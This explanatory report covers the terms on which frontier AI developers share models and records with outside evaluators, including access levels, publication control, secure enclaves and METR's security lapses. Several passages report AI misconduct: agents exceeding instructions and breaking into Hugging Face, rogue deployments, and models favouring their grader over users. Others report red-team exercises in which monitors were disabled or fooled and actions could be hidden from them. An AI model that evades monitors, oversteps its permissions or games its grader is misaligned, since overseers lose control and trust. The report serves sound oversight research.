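# What keeps AI developers sharing data with independent evaluators

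## What do developers and evaluators share, and who controls it?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. An independent evaluator is an outside organization, not owned by the developer, that tests those models or reviews the developer's claims about their safety. An evaluation usually consists of a series of questions or scenarios and an analysis of the model's responses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), some evaluations measure ability in fields such as hacking or biology, some look for unwanted behaviour such as lying, and others examine a company's safety procedures rather than its model. The developer alone decides who can access a model before release, and most records about the model stay inside the company even after release, so outsiders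 need the developer's cooperation to study an unreleased model or those records.

The evaluators are non-profits, commercial firms and government institutes. The non-profit METR, which measures how much work AI systems can do without human help, appears in most of the arrangements so far. It takes no payment for this work, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units companies use to meter model use. Transluce and SecureBio are also non-profits. Anthropic chose a commercial firm, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the developer's premises or systems. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments under voluntary agreements with developers.

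The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of developers, wrote that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. The same names recur. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed its outside testers as the two government institutes, METR, Pattern Labs and Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers. METR and Apollo were also among the four assessors that OpenAI chose in November 2026.

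### From developer to evaluator

The simplest form of sharing is query access, where the evaluator sends prompts to a model and reads its answers. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and answers. An evaluator testing for a dangerous ability therefore often gets a refusal and can't tell whether the model has the ability. To avoid this, evaluators ask for a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the refusal training, or for access with the classifiers switched off. OpenAI gave UK AISI model variants with some protections lifted for its tests of biological misuse, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

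OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported outside tests on early checkpoints (saved stages of a model's training). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint is too late, because some of the worst failures may happen while the company is using the model internally, long before its public release.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The raw text can help an evaluator tell whether a model is unable to do a task, or is refusing or deliberately underperforming. In a METR exercise in February and March 2026, every participating developer supplied raw chains of thought from its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

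A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. A developer can give an evaluator access to the weights without handing over a file. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the model but cannot copy it.

Much of the rest consists of records. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo is to receive code, datasets, and the results, reasoning and rewards from reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) for its pilot at OpenAI. METR is to examine the monitoring records of misbehaviour from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists transcripts of past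 training and evaluation runs, and safety-case documents, which set out a developer's argument that a system is safe enough to train or use.

Of the things developers share, conversations with staff are probably the hardest to replace with documents. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of OpenAI's new assessors could read the company's internal Slack, where employees talk to one another.

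### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts most of this material into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level specifies how deeply evaluators can access the model and how much information they get about it. The paper starts from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it.

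| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box, minimal information | Send prompts and read outputs, possibly with chains of thought, several checkpoints or the safety filters off | The developer's standing instructions to the model, topics left out of the training data, a list of safety measures |
| AL2: grey-box, substantial information | Also see the probability of each possible next word and some internal signals; train the model further on the evaluator's own data | The share of hazardous material in the training data, the methods and sample sizes of internal tests, how well the filters perform |
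| AL3: white-box, comprehensive information | Also view and change the model's internal states, set the objective of further training, and test the filters separately | The detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, the data behind the safety training |

With AL1, an evaluator can find out whether a model with its filters off will write working attack code on request. The evaluator cannot rule out a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, because there are far too many possible prompts to try. Evaluators at this level may also receive very little information. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, and Charnock and colleagues count such a yes-or-no statement as minimal disclosure.

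With AL2, an evaluator can investigate whether further training would bring out a dangerous ability that the model does not normally show. The evaluator can also see some of the model's internal signals but cannot alter them, and so cannot establish whether a particular signal causes a deceptive answer. AL3 lets the evaluator alter those signals and observe the effect. Even with AL3, an evaluator may not know whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs, or what staff do when an alarm goes off. The disclosures that Charnock and colleagues list include the types of incident a company tracks, but not incident logs or interviews with employees. They focus on dangerous capabilities, whereas Apollo argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model.

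The borders between the levels are somewhat arbitrary. Casper and colleagues, who took the terms black, grey and white box from software testing, put all further training in the white-box category, while Charnock and colleagues allow ordinary further training at the grey-box level. Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper also has a separate term, outside-the-box access, for code, documentation, data and internal findings. The separation is useful because an evaluator can have a low level of access to the model and a high level of access to information about it. Transluce's staff will read raw chains of thought, which Charnock and colleagues still class as black-box access, but they also review internal transcripts of a kind that Charnock and colleagues reserve for higher levels of information. One kind of access also does not make up for the lack of another, since a backdoor stays hard to find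 through prompts alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training data.

Evaluators also have limited time. Under the Code of Practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, testers can run their existing tests but can hardly design new ones or repeat those that failed.

### From evaluator to developer

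Evaluators also share data with developers, first of all their findings. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI, which had early access to ChatGPT Agent, found two unknown security flaws and built an attack that succeeded about half the time. TMCnet reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In the February and March 2026 exercise, METR wrote a private report for each participant before writing the public one.

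Evaluators also bring test tasks. OpenAI mentions METR's time-horizon evaluation as one of the outside tests that supplement its own. This evaluation estimates how long a task a model can complete. Transluce may run some of its own tools and evaluations on the models it examines.

A test loses much of its value once the developer knows the questions. Casper and colleagues warn that the developer can then change how a model behaves on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Evaluators therefore have reason to keep some questions hidden from the developer. This is difficult when the test runs on the developer's computers, where the developer can in principle log every prompt.

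### The host and what it controls

An evaluation's infrastructure is the models, computers, logs, test sets and software it runs on. The host is the party that controls this infrastructure and can therefore grant, shape or end access. The developer is usually the host. An evaluator becomes the host when it keeps a test set on its own machines and lets developers submit models, or when it downloads a model with public weights. METR has evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen with no involvement from their developers.

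Host control means the decisions the host keeps for itself: scope, people, place, contact with staff, redaction and exit. OpenAI's pilots of November 2026 include most of these. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and provides the devices and workspace they use on site. Apollo's team can speak only with authorised employees, though it may suggest names. OpenAI can also ask for confidential material to be redacted from a report before publication. Exit covers who may end an arrangement and whether the public learns of it.

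People disagree about how much control a developer can have over an independent evaluation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what assessors examine. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. OpenAI responded to similar criticism by saying that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce, which has agreed to the terms, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

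### Access once, access again, and an independent finding

A developer that gives evaluators access once has not promised to do so again. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit work on site for two days. It then invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. The investigators still had more material than they could read, and they gave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

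Repeated access is more common for METR. It lists twelve evaluation reports made in partnership with developers, dated from March 2023 to September 2026, and nine of them cover an OpenAI model. The reports are unevenly spaced, with almost seventeen months between the first and the second. METR designed its February and March 2026 exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company has a new model to release, and it lists a second round for August to October.

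Editorial independence is an evaluator's freedom to reach and publish its own conclusions, and an evaluator can return many times without having it. Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, needs the company's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier do not, and neither does METR, which is alone in the top tier and also has access close to an employee's. Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about such models, although the unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Evaluators have had to negotiate publication rights separately from access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed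 sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October 2026, weeks after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Both companies disputed at least part of that description.

### Timeline

- 17 March 2023: METR reports on GPT-4 and Claude, its first listed evaluation in partnership with developers.
- 7 August 2024: METR's next partnership report appears, on GPT-4o.
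- July 2025: CAISI and OpenAI work together to find security flaws in ChatGPT Agent.
- February to March 2026: METR runs its first industry-wide risk assessment, with access to participants' internal models.
- August to October 2026: METR runs the second round.
- 12 September 2026: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matches a pledge by Anthropic to embed outside evaluators with employee-level access, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, records.
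- Late September 2026: Six companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, sign a White House document that commits them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.
- October 2026: Anthropic gives six METR researchers employee-level access.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors.

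## When does it pay a developer to keep sharing?

Whether a developer shares again after a first evaluation depends partly on what it gets back, such as faults found, credibility or access to others' data. Zable and Verhulst (2026), in *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, gathered the views of nineteen senior data practitioners and concluded that data sharing in general needs stronger incentives and better ways to share the benefits. Otherwise, contributors who feel exploited may restrict access. The study did not cover AI evaluation, where the return is easier to identify because evaluators often give the developer a list of faults.

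OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gives assessors early checkpoints, some of its own test results, models with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, chains of thought. It says it offers every assessor payment in money or model credits, whatever the result, though some decline. In return, OpenAI expects a check on its own conclusions, help with its blind spots and more public trust. Under the 2025 terms, it also reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, which limits how much an evaluation can hurt it.

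### What the developer gains

The best-documented benefit to developers is that evaluators find faults that developers can then fix. In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and websites on a user's behalf. CAISI found two flaws that could in some circumstances have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It found a way past those protections only after further analysis, with a team that knew both conventional computer security and machine learning.

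A longer collaboration with UK AISI found more faults. It began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its rules or trained its classifiers. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked across the whole system, and developing one set off many warnings. Each further round on the same safeguards therefore probably finds fewer faults, until a new model or product introduces new ones.

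Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the work as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that security improvements followed, but refers readers to the companies' own posts for details. UK AISI also describes the work as useful to both sides. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers secure their systems.

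Outsiders have also found faults in the systems developers use to monitor their AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving agent, and who disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would have great difficulty doing the same. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, ran a similar exercise at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, one flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page private report and said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards,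 but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

These exercises also gave the companies early warning of weaknesses that a more capable agent might later have used. Apollo Research's work with OpenAI gave warning of a different problem. As reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what their grader prefers over what users ask for, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A developer that learns this during training can still change how the model is trained.

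An early warning does little for a developer if it is too general to act on. In its report on the February and March 2026 exercise, METR wrote that it expected "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months. OpenAI had taken part in the exercise, and that July its agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's warning did not point to an attack of that kind, and it is hard to say what OpenAI could have done differently because of it.

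Evaluators can also improve a developer's own safety documents. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version, dated 11 February, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR a revised version on 3 March, and METR expected the public version to change accordingly.

The evidence for credibility is weaker and differs by audience. Governments seem to matter most. OpenAI says its work with the two institutes lets it draw on their national security expertise, and CAISI has a presidential mandate to work with American developers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, AI companies also present outside evaluators as a way to make the technology safer without slowing it down. A developer that fears stricter rules therefore has a reason to help outside evaluation succeed.

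OpenAI claims that its collaborations with outside evaluators increase adoption of AI, but gives no figures. An Anthropic employee started the collaboration in which METR tested the company's monitors, which suggests that at least some employees want outside scrutiny. This one case doesn't show that scrutiny helps a company recruit or keep staff.

### What the developer pays

Engineering support is the most regular burden on developers. OpenAI built custom test configurations for UK AISI and met with it about once a week. Anthropic said it had to provide significant science and engineering support in its early work with METR. Reviewing a developer's methods can take less work than repeating its experiments. When OpenAI wanted outside scrutiny of a large experiment on its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked assessors to review the methods and results, because few outsiders had the infrastructure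 to run the experiment themselves. The review still took several weeks.

Some of the engineering work probably falls mainly in the first round. METR thanked staff at the four participating companies for putting substantial effort into a process with "no established template". A developer that has done this work can reuse the template, the security arrangements and some of the software in a second round, which gives it a reason to continue.

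Delaying a release could cost a developer far more. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before the release of any frontier model, about as long as OpenAI spent evaluating GPT-4. Developers now release models so often that a six-month wait would be expensive. They have mostly avoided this cost by giving evaluators little time before a release or by separating the evaluation from the release. METR's February and March exercise delayed no launches because it assessed the companies' internal use of AI over a fixed period.

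Developers also fear that trade secrets and model details will leak through a publication, a theft from the evaluator or a researcher who later joins a rival. The fear has some basis. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Unfavourable findings are the drawback most likely to make a developer stop sharing. In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's report on the risks of AI that automates AI research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the sample size and the wording of the questions, and said it is hard to get accurate answers from such surveys.

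Some developers may prefer not to know about faults in their systems. Anderljung and colleagues point out that a company can have an incentive to "put blinders on", because it may have to fix or disclose any fault it knows about. An evaluation that finds a fault therefore creates both a benefit and a liability. They also argue that whoever controls access can in practice veto any scrutiny. A developer that dislikes where an evaluation is heading may be able to block the next one instead of disputing the findings.

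### A simple model of staying or leaving

A repeated choice of this kind can be put into a small model. The model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that an evaluator has found something damaging and that the developer can prevent publication only by leaving the arrangement. Four quantities matter:

- g is the net gain from each future round, after engineering and other ordinary costs.
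- d is the weight the developer puts on the next round compared with the present one, between 0 and 1. It is lower if managers are impatient or doubt that there will be a next round.
- D is the cost of letting the damaging finding be published.
- X is the penalty for leaving, such as bad publicity or a government's displeasure.

If the developer stays, it pays D now. The next round is then worth d·g to it, the one after that d²·g, and so on. These amounts add up to d·g/(1 − d). If the developer leaves, it loses the future gains and pays X. Staying is at least as good as leaving when d·g/(1 − d) − D is no lower than −X, or, rearranged:

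D ≤ X + d·g/(1 − d)

The right side is the largest damage the developer will accept to keep the arrangement going. With g = 4 and D = 30, the result depends on d and X:

| Weight on the next round (d) | Penalty for leaving (X) | Largest damage accepted | Decision when D = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 16 | Leaves |
| 0.9 | 0 | 36 | Stays |
| 0.8 | 15 | 31 | Stays |

A fairly small increase in d more than doubles the damage the developer will accept. With no penalty for leaving, the developer stays only if d is at least about 0.88. At d = 0.8, keeping it would require either a penalty of at least 14 or an increase in g from 4 to 7.5. An agreement that makes another round more likely can therefore help even if it changes nothing else.

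The terms of an arrangement change these quantities. A silent exit, which lets a participant leave without the public being told, keeps X low. Redactions reduce D, and time to repair a fault before the public hears of it also reduces D. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this repair time among the principles OpenAI wants outside assessors to follow. But a term that lowers D can also remove information the public needs, so an arrangement may last longer because it reveals less.

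The model leaves out uncertainty, among other things. Developers usually agree to an evaluation before anyone knows the findings. If this round has a one-in-four chance of a finding that does 30 in damage, the expected damage is 7.5, well below the limit of 16 in the first row. The same developer might therefore give up its veto in advance and regret it later. Future rounds are worth less if they are risky too. Suppose one in ten brings another finding that does 30 in damage, and the developer always lets it be published. The average net gain per round then falls from 4 to 1. Even with d = 0.9, the developer would accept damage of only 9, which is less than 30, so it would leave.

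The model also has only one evaluator. A developer with several can drop one and still claim to support outside testing, which lowers X. But a second evaluator may find the same fault, and then dropping the first achieves little.

People within a company may also disagree about whether to keep sharing, with safety staff pressing for another round while lawyers or product managers oppose it. Employees who resign in protest can make leaving more harmful to the company, as can rivals' behaviour. Finally, developers have options besides staying or leaving, such as inviting the evaluator back but showing it less, which would count as staying under the model.

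### The gap of 2023 to 2024

The model only partly explains how METR's first work with developers ended. In 2023 METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. METR later insisted that these were informal pilots or research collaborations, not audits. It had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect a decision to release. METR could not train GPT-4 further and never had the version that OpenAI released.

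Special access then appears to have stopped. METR did not have the continuing relationships with the main developers and routine pre-release access that many people in AI safety believed it had in early 2024. In the only recent case in the public record of a developer giving an outside evaluator early access, Google DeepMind had shared models with UK AISI. That access was shallow, since the models kept their safety training and the testers could not train them further. The gap in METR's reports lasted until August 2024.

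Fear of a damaging publication can't easily explain this gap. The non-disclosure agreements had already brought D close to zero, and X was also close to zero because there was no formal commitment. In the model, a developer in that position stays whenever g is positive. Either the developers thought the burden of another round would outweigh its benefits, or something outside the model caused the gap.

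Both explanations are plausible. The pilots took engineering time, and the 2023 tests were probably less useful to the companies than later ones, because the models could do less unaided and had fewer dangerous abilities to find. METR's first priority was the science of evaluation, and it was not trying to become a permanent auditor. It said that any expansion depended on hiring, government action and companies' willingness to give the necessary access. But it was already talking to companies about formal arrangements, so its priorities are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The gap does show that a developer can let access lapse without a dispute.

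### Did benefit or public pressure bring access back?

Most of the return came before the incidents of summer 2026, so the incidents cannot have caused it. METR's reviews of OpenAI's gpt-oss methods and of an Anthropic sabotage report both appeared in October 2025. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. By late March METR had finished three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's monitors, and in June it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it had carried out before the model's release.

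Reciprocal benefit explains this period fairly well. Models had become agents that worked for long stretches inside the companies, so a fault in the monitoring could do more harm and finding it was more valuable. The developers also agreed to take part again on terms that exposed them to more criticism. METR says that the February and March exercise involved more non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations, and the companies had no right to approve the public report.

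That exercise provides only limited evidence. Any company could have left it silently, so the record would look the same even if another developer had started and withdrawn. METR also admits that its need for good working relationships affected some of its judgements, including how hard it fought redactions. Participants may therefore have risked little damage.

Anthropic is the best test of whether a developer keeps sharing after criticism. METR published its unfavourable review in May, and in October Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to an employee's. In November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its central estimate, as Mowshowitz summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of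 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz and others read this as a sign that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little human help. Anthropic had the analysis of possible bottlenecks redacted, and METR said the public version lacked some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

In the model's terms, Anthropic's limit was higher than the damage it expected. That could be because it valued future rounds highly, because it had much to lose by leaving, or because neither publication did much harm. A technical review that few customers read is a weaker test of whether a developer will keep sharing than a finding that delays a product.

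Public pressure becomes much harder to dismiss after July 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face became the main argument for deeper access, and Apollo Research cited it in September as a failure that testing a finished model could not have caught. The Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) counts a new case of agents exceeding their instructions every week or two from late August. Anthropic said it let METR in because it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions. That is closer to a response to public concern than to a wish for free fault-finding, though a company may have both motives.

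The evidence that pressure played a role is stronger for OpenAI. It announced its four embedded assessors in the same week that California sued it over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies had signed in September. ITPro concludes that political pressure forced the company to act. Mowshowitz disagrees and gives OpenAI some credit because, in his view, nobody was forcing it to do anything. They apply different standards for what counts as being forced. The accord gave OpenAI a public commitment to keep, which made refusing harder but not impossible.

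The pilots' content suggests both motives. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will help find the causes of unwanted behaviour during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo's pilot continues joint research that began before the incidents. A company would want both projects even without outside scrutiny. But as Mother Jones noted, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's alignment assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The access also falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. Pressure seems to have influenced OpenAI's decision to announce a programme more than it influenced how much outsiders would see.

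Reciprocal benefit probably brought evaluators back, and the incidents then widened their access and made withdrawing more damaging for a developer. According to NPR, Altman told a conference in November that outside opinions on safety would be "increasingly important and valuable", which fits either motive. Apollo's pilot is due to last four months, so OpenAI may have to decide on another round in the spring of 2027. If the incidents have left the news by then, withdrawing will do less damage, so renewing on equal or better terms would be stronger evidence of reciprocal benefit than anything OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026.

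## What does a developer fear losing, and what reduces the fear?

A developer that expects to gain from another evaluation may still refuse it for fear of a leak. A leak can do more lasting harm than bad publicity, because a rival that learns how to train a model more cheaply keeps that knowledge. Evaluators also have secrets to protect, mainly their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls the conflict between the two sides' need for secrecy the mutual privacy problem.

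They define a privacy problem using sets. P_M and P_E are what the model's owner and the evaluator each want to keep private from the other, and R_M and R_E are what each requires from the other. A privacy problem exists when the evaluator requires something the owner wants to hide (P_M ∩ R_E is not empty). The problem is mutual when the owner also requires something the evaluator wants to hide (P_E ∩ R_M is not empty).

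| | Wants to keep private | Requires from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, architecture (the model's internal structure), training methods and data, versions without safeguards, details of the safeguards | Assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and keeps its material secure |
| Evaluator | Test questions, methods and scoring | The exact version under test, a version without safeguards, training data, internal signals, some details of architecture and training |

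Developers are reluctant to share data partly for commercial reasons. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a rival that learned a developer's improvements could save a lot of computing power. Developers also have legal reasons, because training data may include personal or copyrighted material.

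A developer needs to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed work, but it rarely needs the test questions. The easiest way to check is to watch the evaluator work, which also reveals the questions and spoils the test.

Knowing how a test works can be enough for a company to distort the result. Volkswagen fitted some cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and it controls the model.

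Keeping the evaluator's methods secret from the developer can also make the evaluation less effective. After METR's early work on one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access to the model would bring many of the same benefits and leave the evaluator more independent. That may be right, but the developer would have to reveal more of its own secrets so that the evaluator could keep its tests private.

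Some of the conflicts are easier to settle. A developer can give each model version an arbitrary identification number, which lets an evaluator check that the tested version is the one on sale without learning how it works. Evaluators get more precise results if they can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, but these can also reveal some of the model's dimensions. Bucknall and colleagues think a contract could address that risk.

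### Technical ways to protect both sides

When a test runs on the developer's own computers, the developer may promise to keep no record of the prompts, but the evaluator usually cannot check whether it kept that promise. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off the company's systems.

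Alternatively, the evaluator can write the test code and send all of it to the developer, which reads and approves it, runs it on its own machines, and returns only the results. Some medical research networks work similarly, keeping patient records at the institution that holds them. This protects the model well but reveals the test to the developer.

Evaluators can also go to the developer in person. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". A year later, METR staff were working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the obstacle was probably the companies' reluctance more than the technology.

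A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could in principle use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular set of answers, while keeping the weights hidden. The two designs that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed assume that the developer sees the entire audit, so they don't protect the evaluator's privacy. A proof that a developer keeps no logs of an evaluator's prompts would protect it better, but Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on one. Cryptographic proofs for frontier models still appear to be proposals.

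A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts the data it is working on, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. The hardware also produces a signed record of the software inside, which each party can check against the software it agreed to before sending anything secret.

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, tried an enclave with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the steps:

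1. Each organisation put its own material on its own server, together with an invented version in the same format.
2. A researcher used the invented versions to write the test code.
3. Both organisations read the code and approved it.
4. The servers sent the actual model and questions to the enclave over an encrypted channel.
5. The enclave ran the code, sent the results to the authorised researcher and shut down.

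The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the material and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The pilot used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for the secrets. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide.

The first test in which both the developer and the evaluators had real secrets to protect came in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it for Google, which supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing organisation AVERI tested the model first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Neither evaluator could see the model's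 weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They belong to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and cover subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. With an enclave, the benchmark's owner doesn't have to trust a developer's promise not to log such prompts. An enclave could also make repeat testing easier, because the owner can reuse prompts the developer hasn't seen.

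The pilot was small, however. The model ran on one graphics processor, while the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between processors could leak information about a model, and researchers have found ways to attack earlier enclaves. Google also owned the cloud on which the test ran, so the evaluators had to rely on Intel and NVIDIA hardware to block Google's access to the test.

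An enclave also suits a fixed set of questions much better than an open investigation. When METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, they noticed gaps in the data and received a fuller set of transcripts only on their last visit, Reuters reported. Nobody could have written and approved the code for that work in advance. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that meet the needs of both developers and data owners, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. Even with good standards for enclaves, embedded evaluators would still depend on ordinary confidentiality.

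### METR's precautions and its two security incidents

METR published its confidentiality practice in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", and puts the level at the start of document and chat channel names. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation can prompt the model or see its answers, and they work on a copy of METR's code that their colleagues cannot open. METR also collects logs from most of its platforms and searches them for signs of stolen accounts or unauthorised access.

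Other rules deal with accidental disclosure. Staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR records slips and near misses. METR warns staff against revealing names in calendar entries, betting on prediction markets with inside knowledge, and confirming that METR has no access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models it does have. Staff may state a specific finding, such as that one company's model did better than another's. Outside official communications, METR asks them not to say that no company has anything close to a given ability. These rules also keep some well-informed opinions from the public.

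The thefts and probes that METR disclosed in August 2026 tested this system. METR (2026) says the March incident began with a researcher who had no access to sensitive material and was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an application that AI had largely written. A flaw in the application silently switched off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its key to the AI models.

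The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR's own evaluations regularly produced heavy traffic and error messages, so neither looked suspicious. Because the credits were free, METR also didn't get the bill that could have alerted an ordinary customer. At that time, nobody could set a spending limit on a key of this type.

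In early May METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers scanned its public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up logins. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left an internal database open to queries through its public website. The database was supposed to hold only non-sensitive results, but it also contained some output from sensitive models. METR took the service down after the tip and restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw, which an outside security researcher eventually found and reported.

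The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no evidence that they discovered the flaw. Its security consultant checked the findings on the March theft and made its own assessment. METR has since separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a head of security and added spending alerts to keys where it can. It showed its account to several partner companies before publishing it and made minor wording changes.

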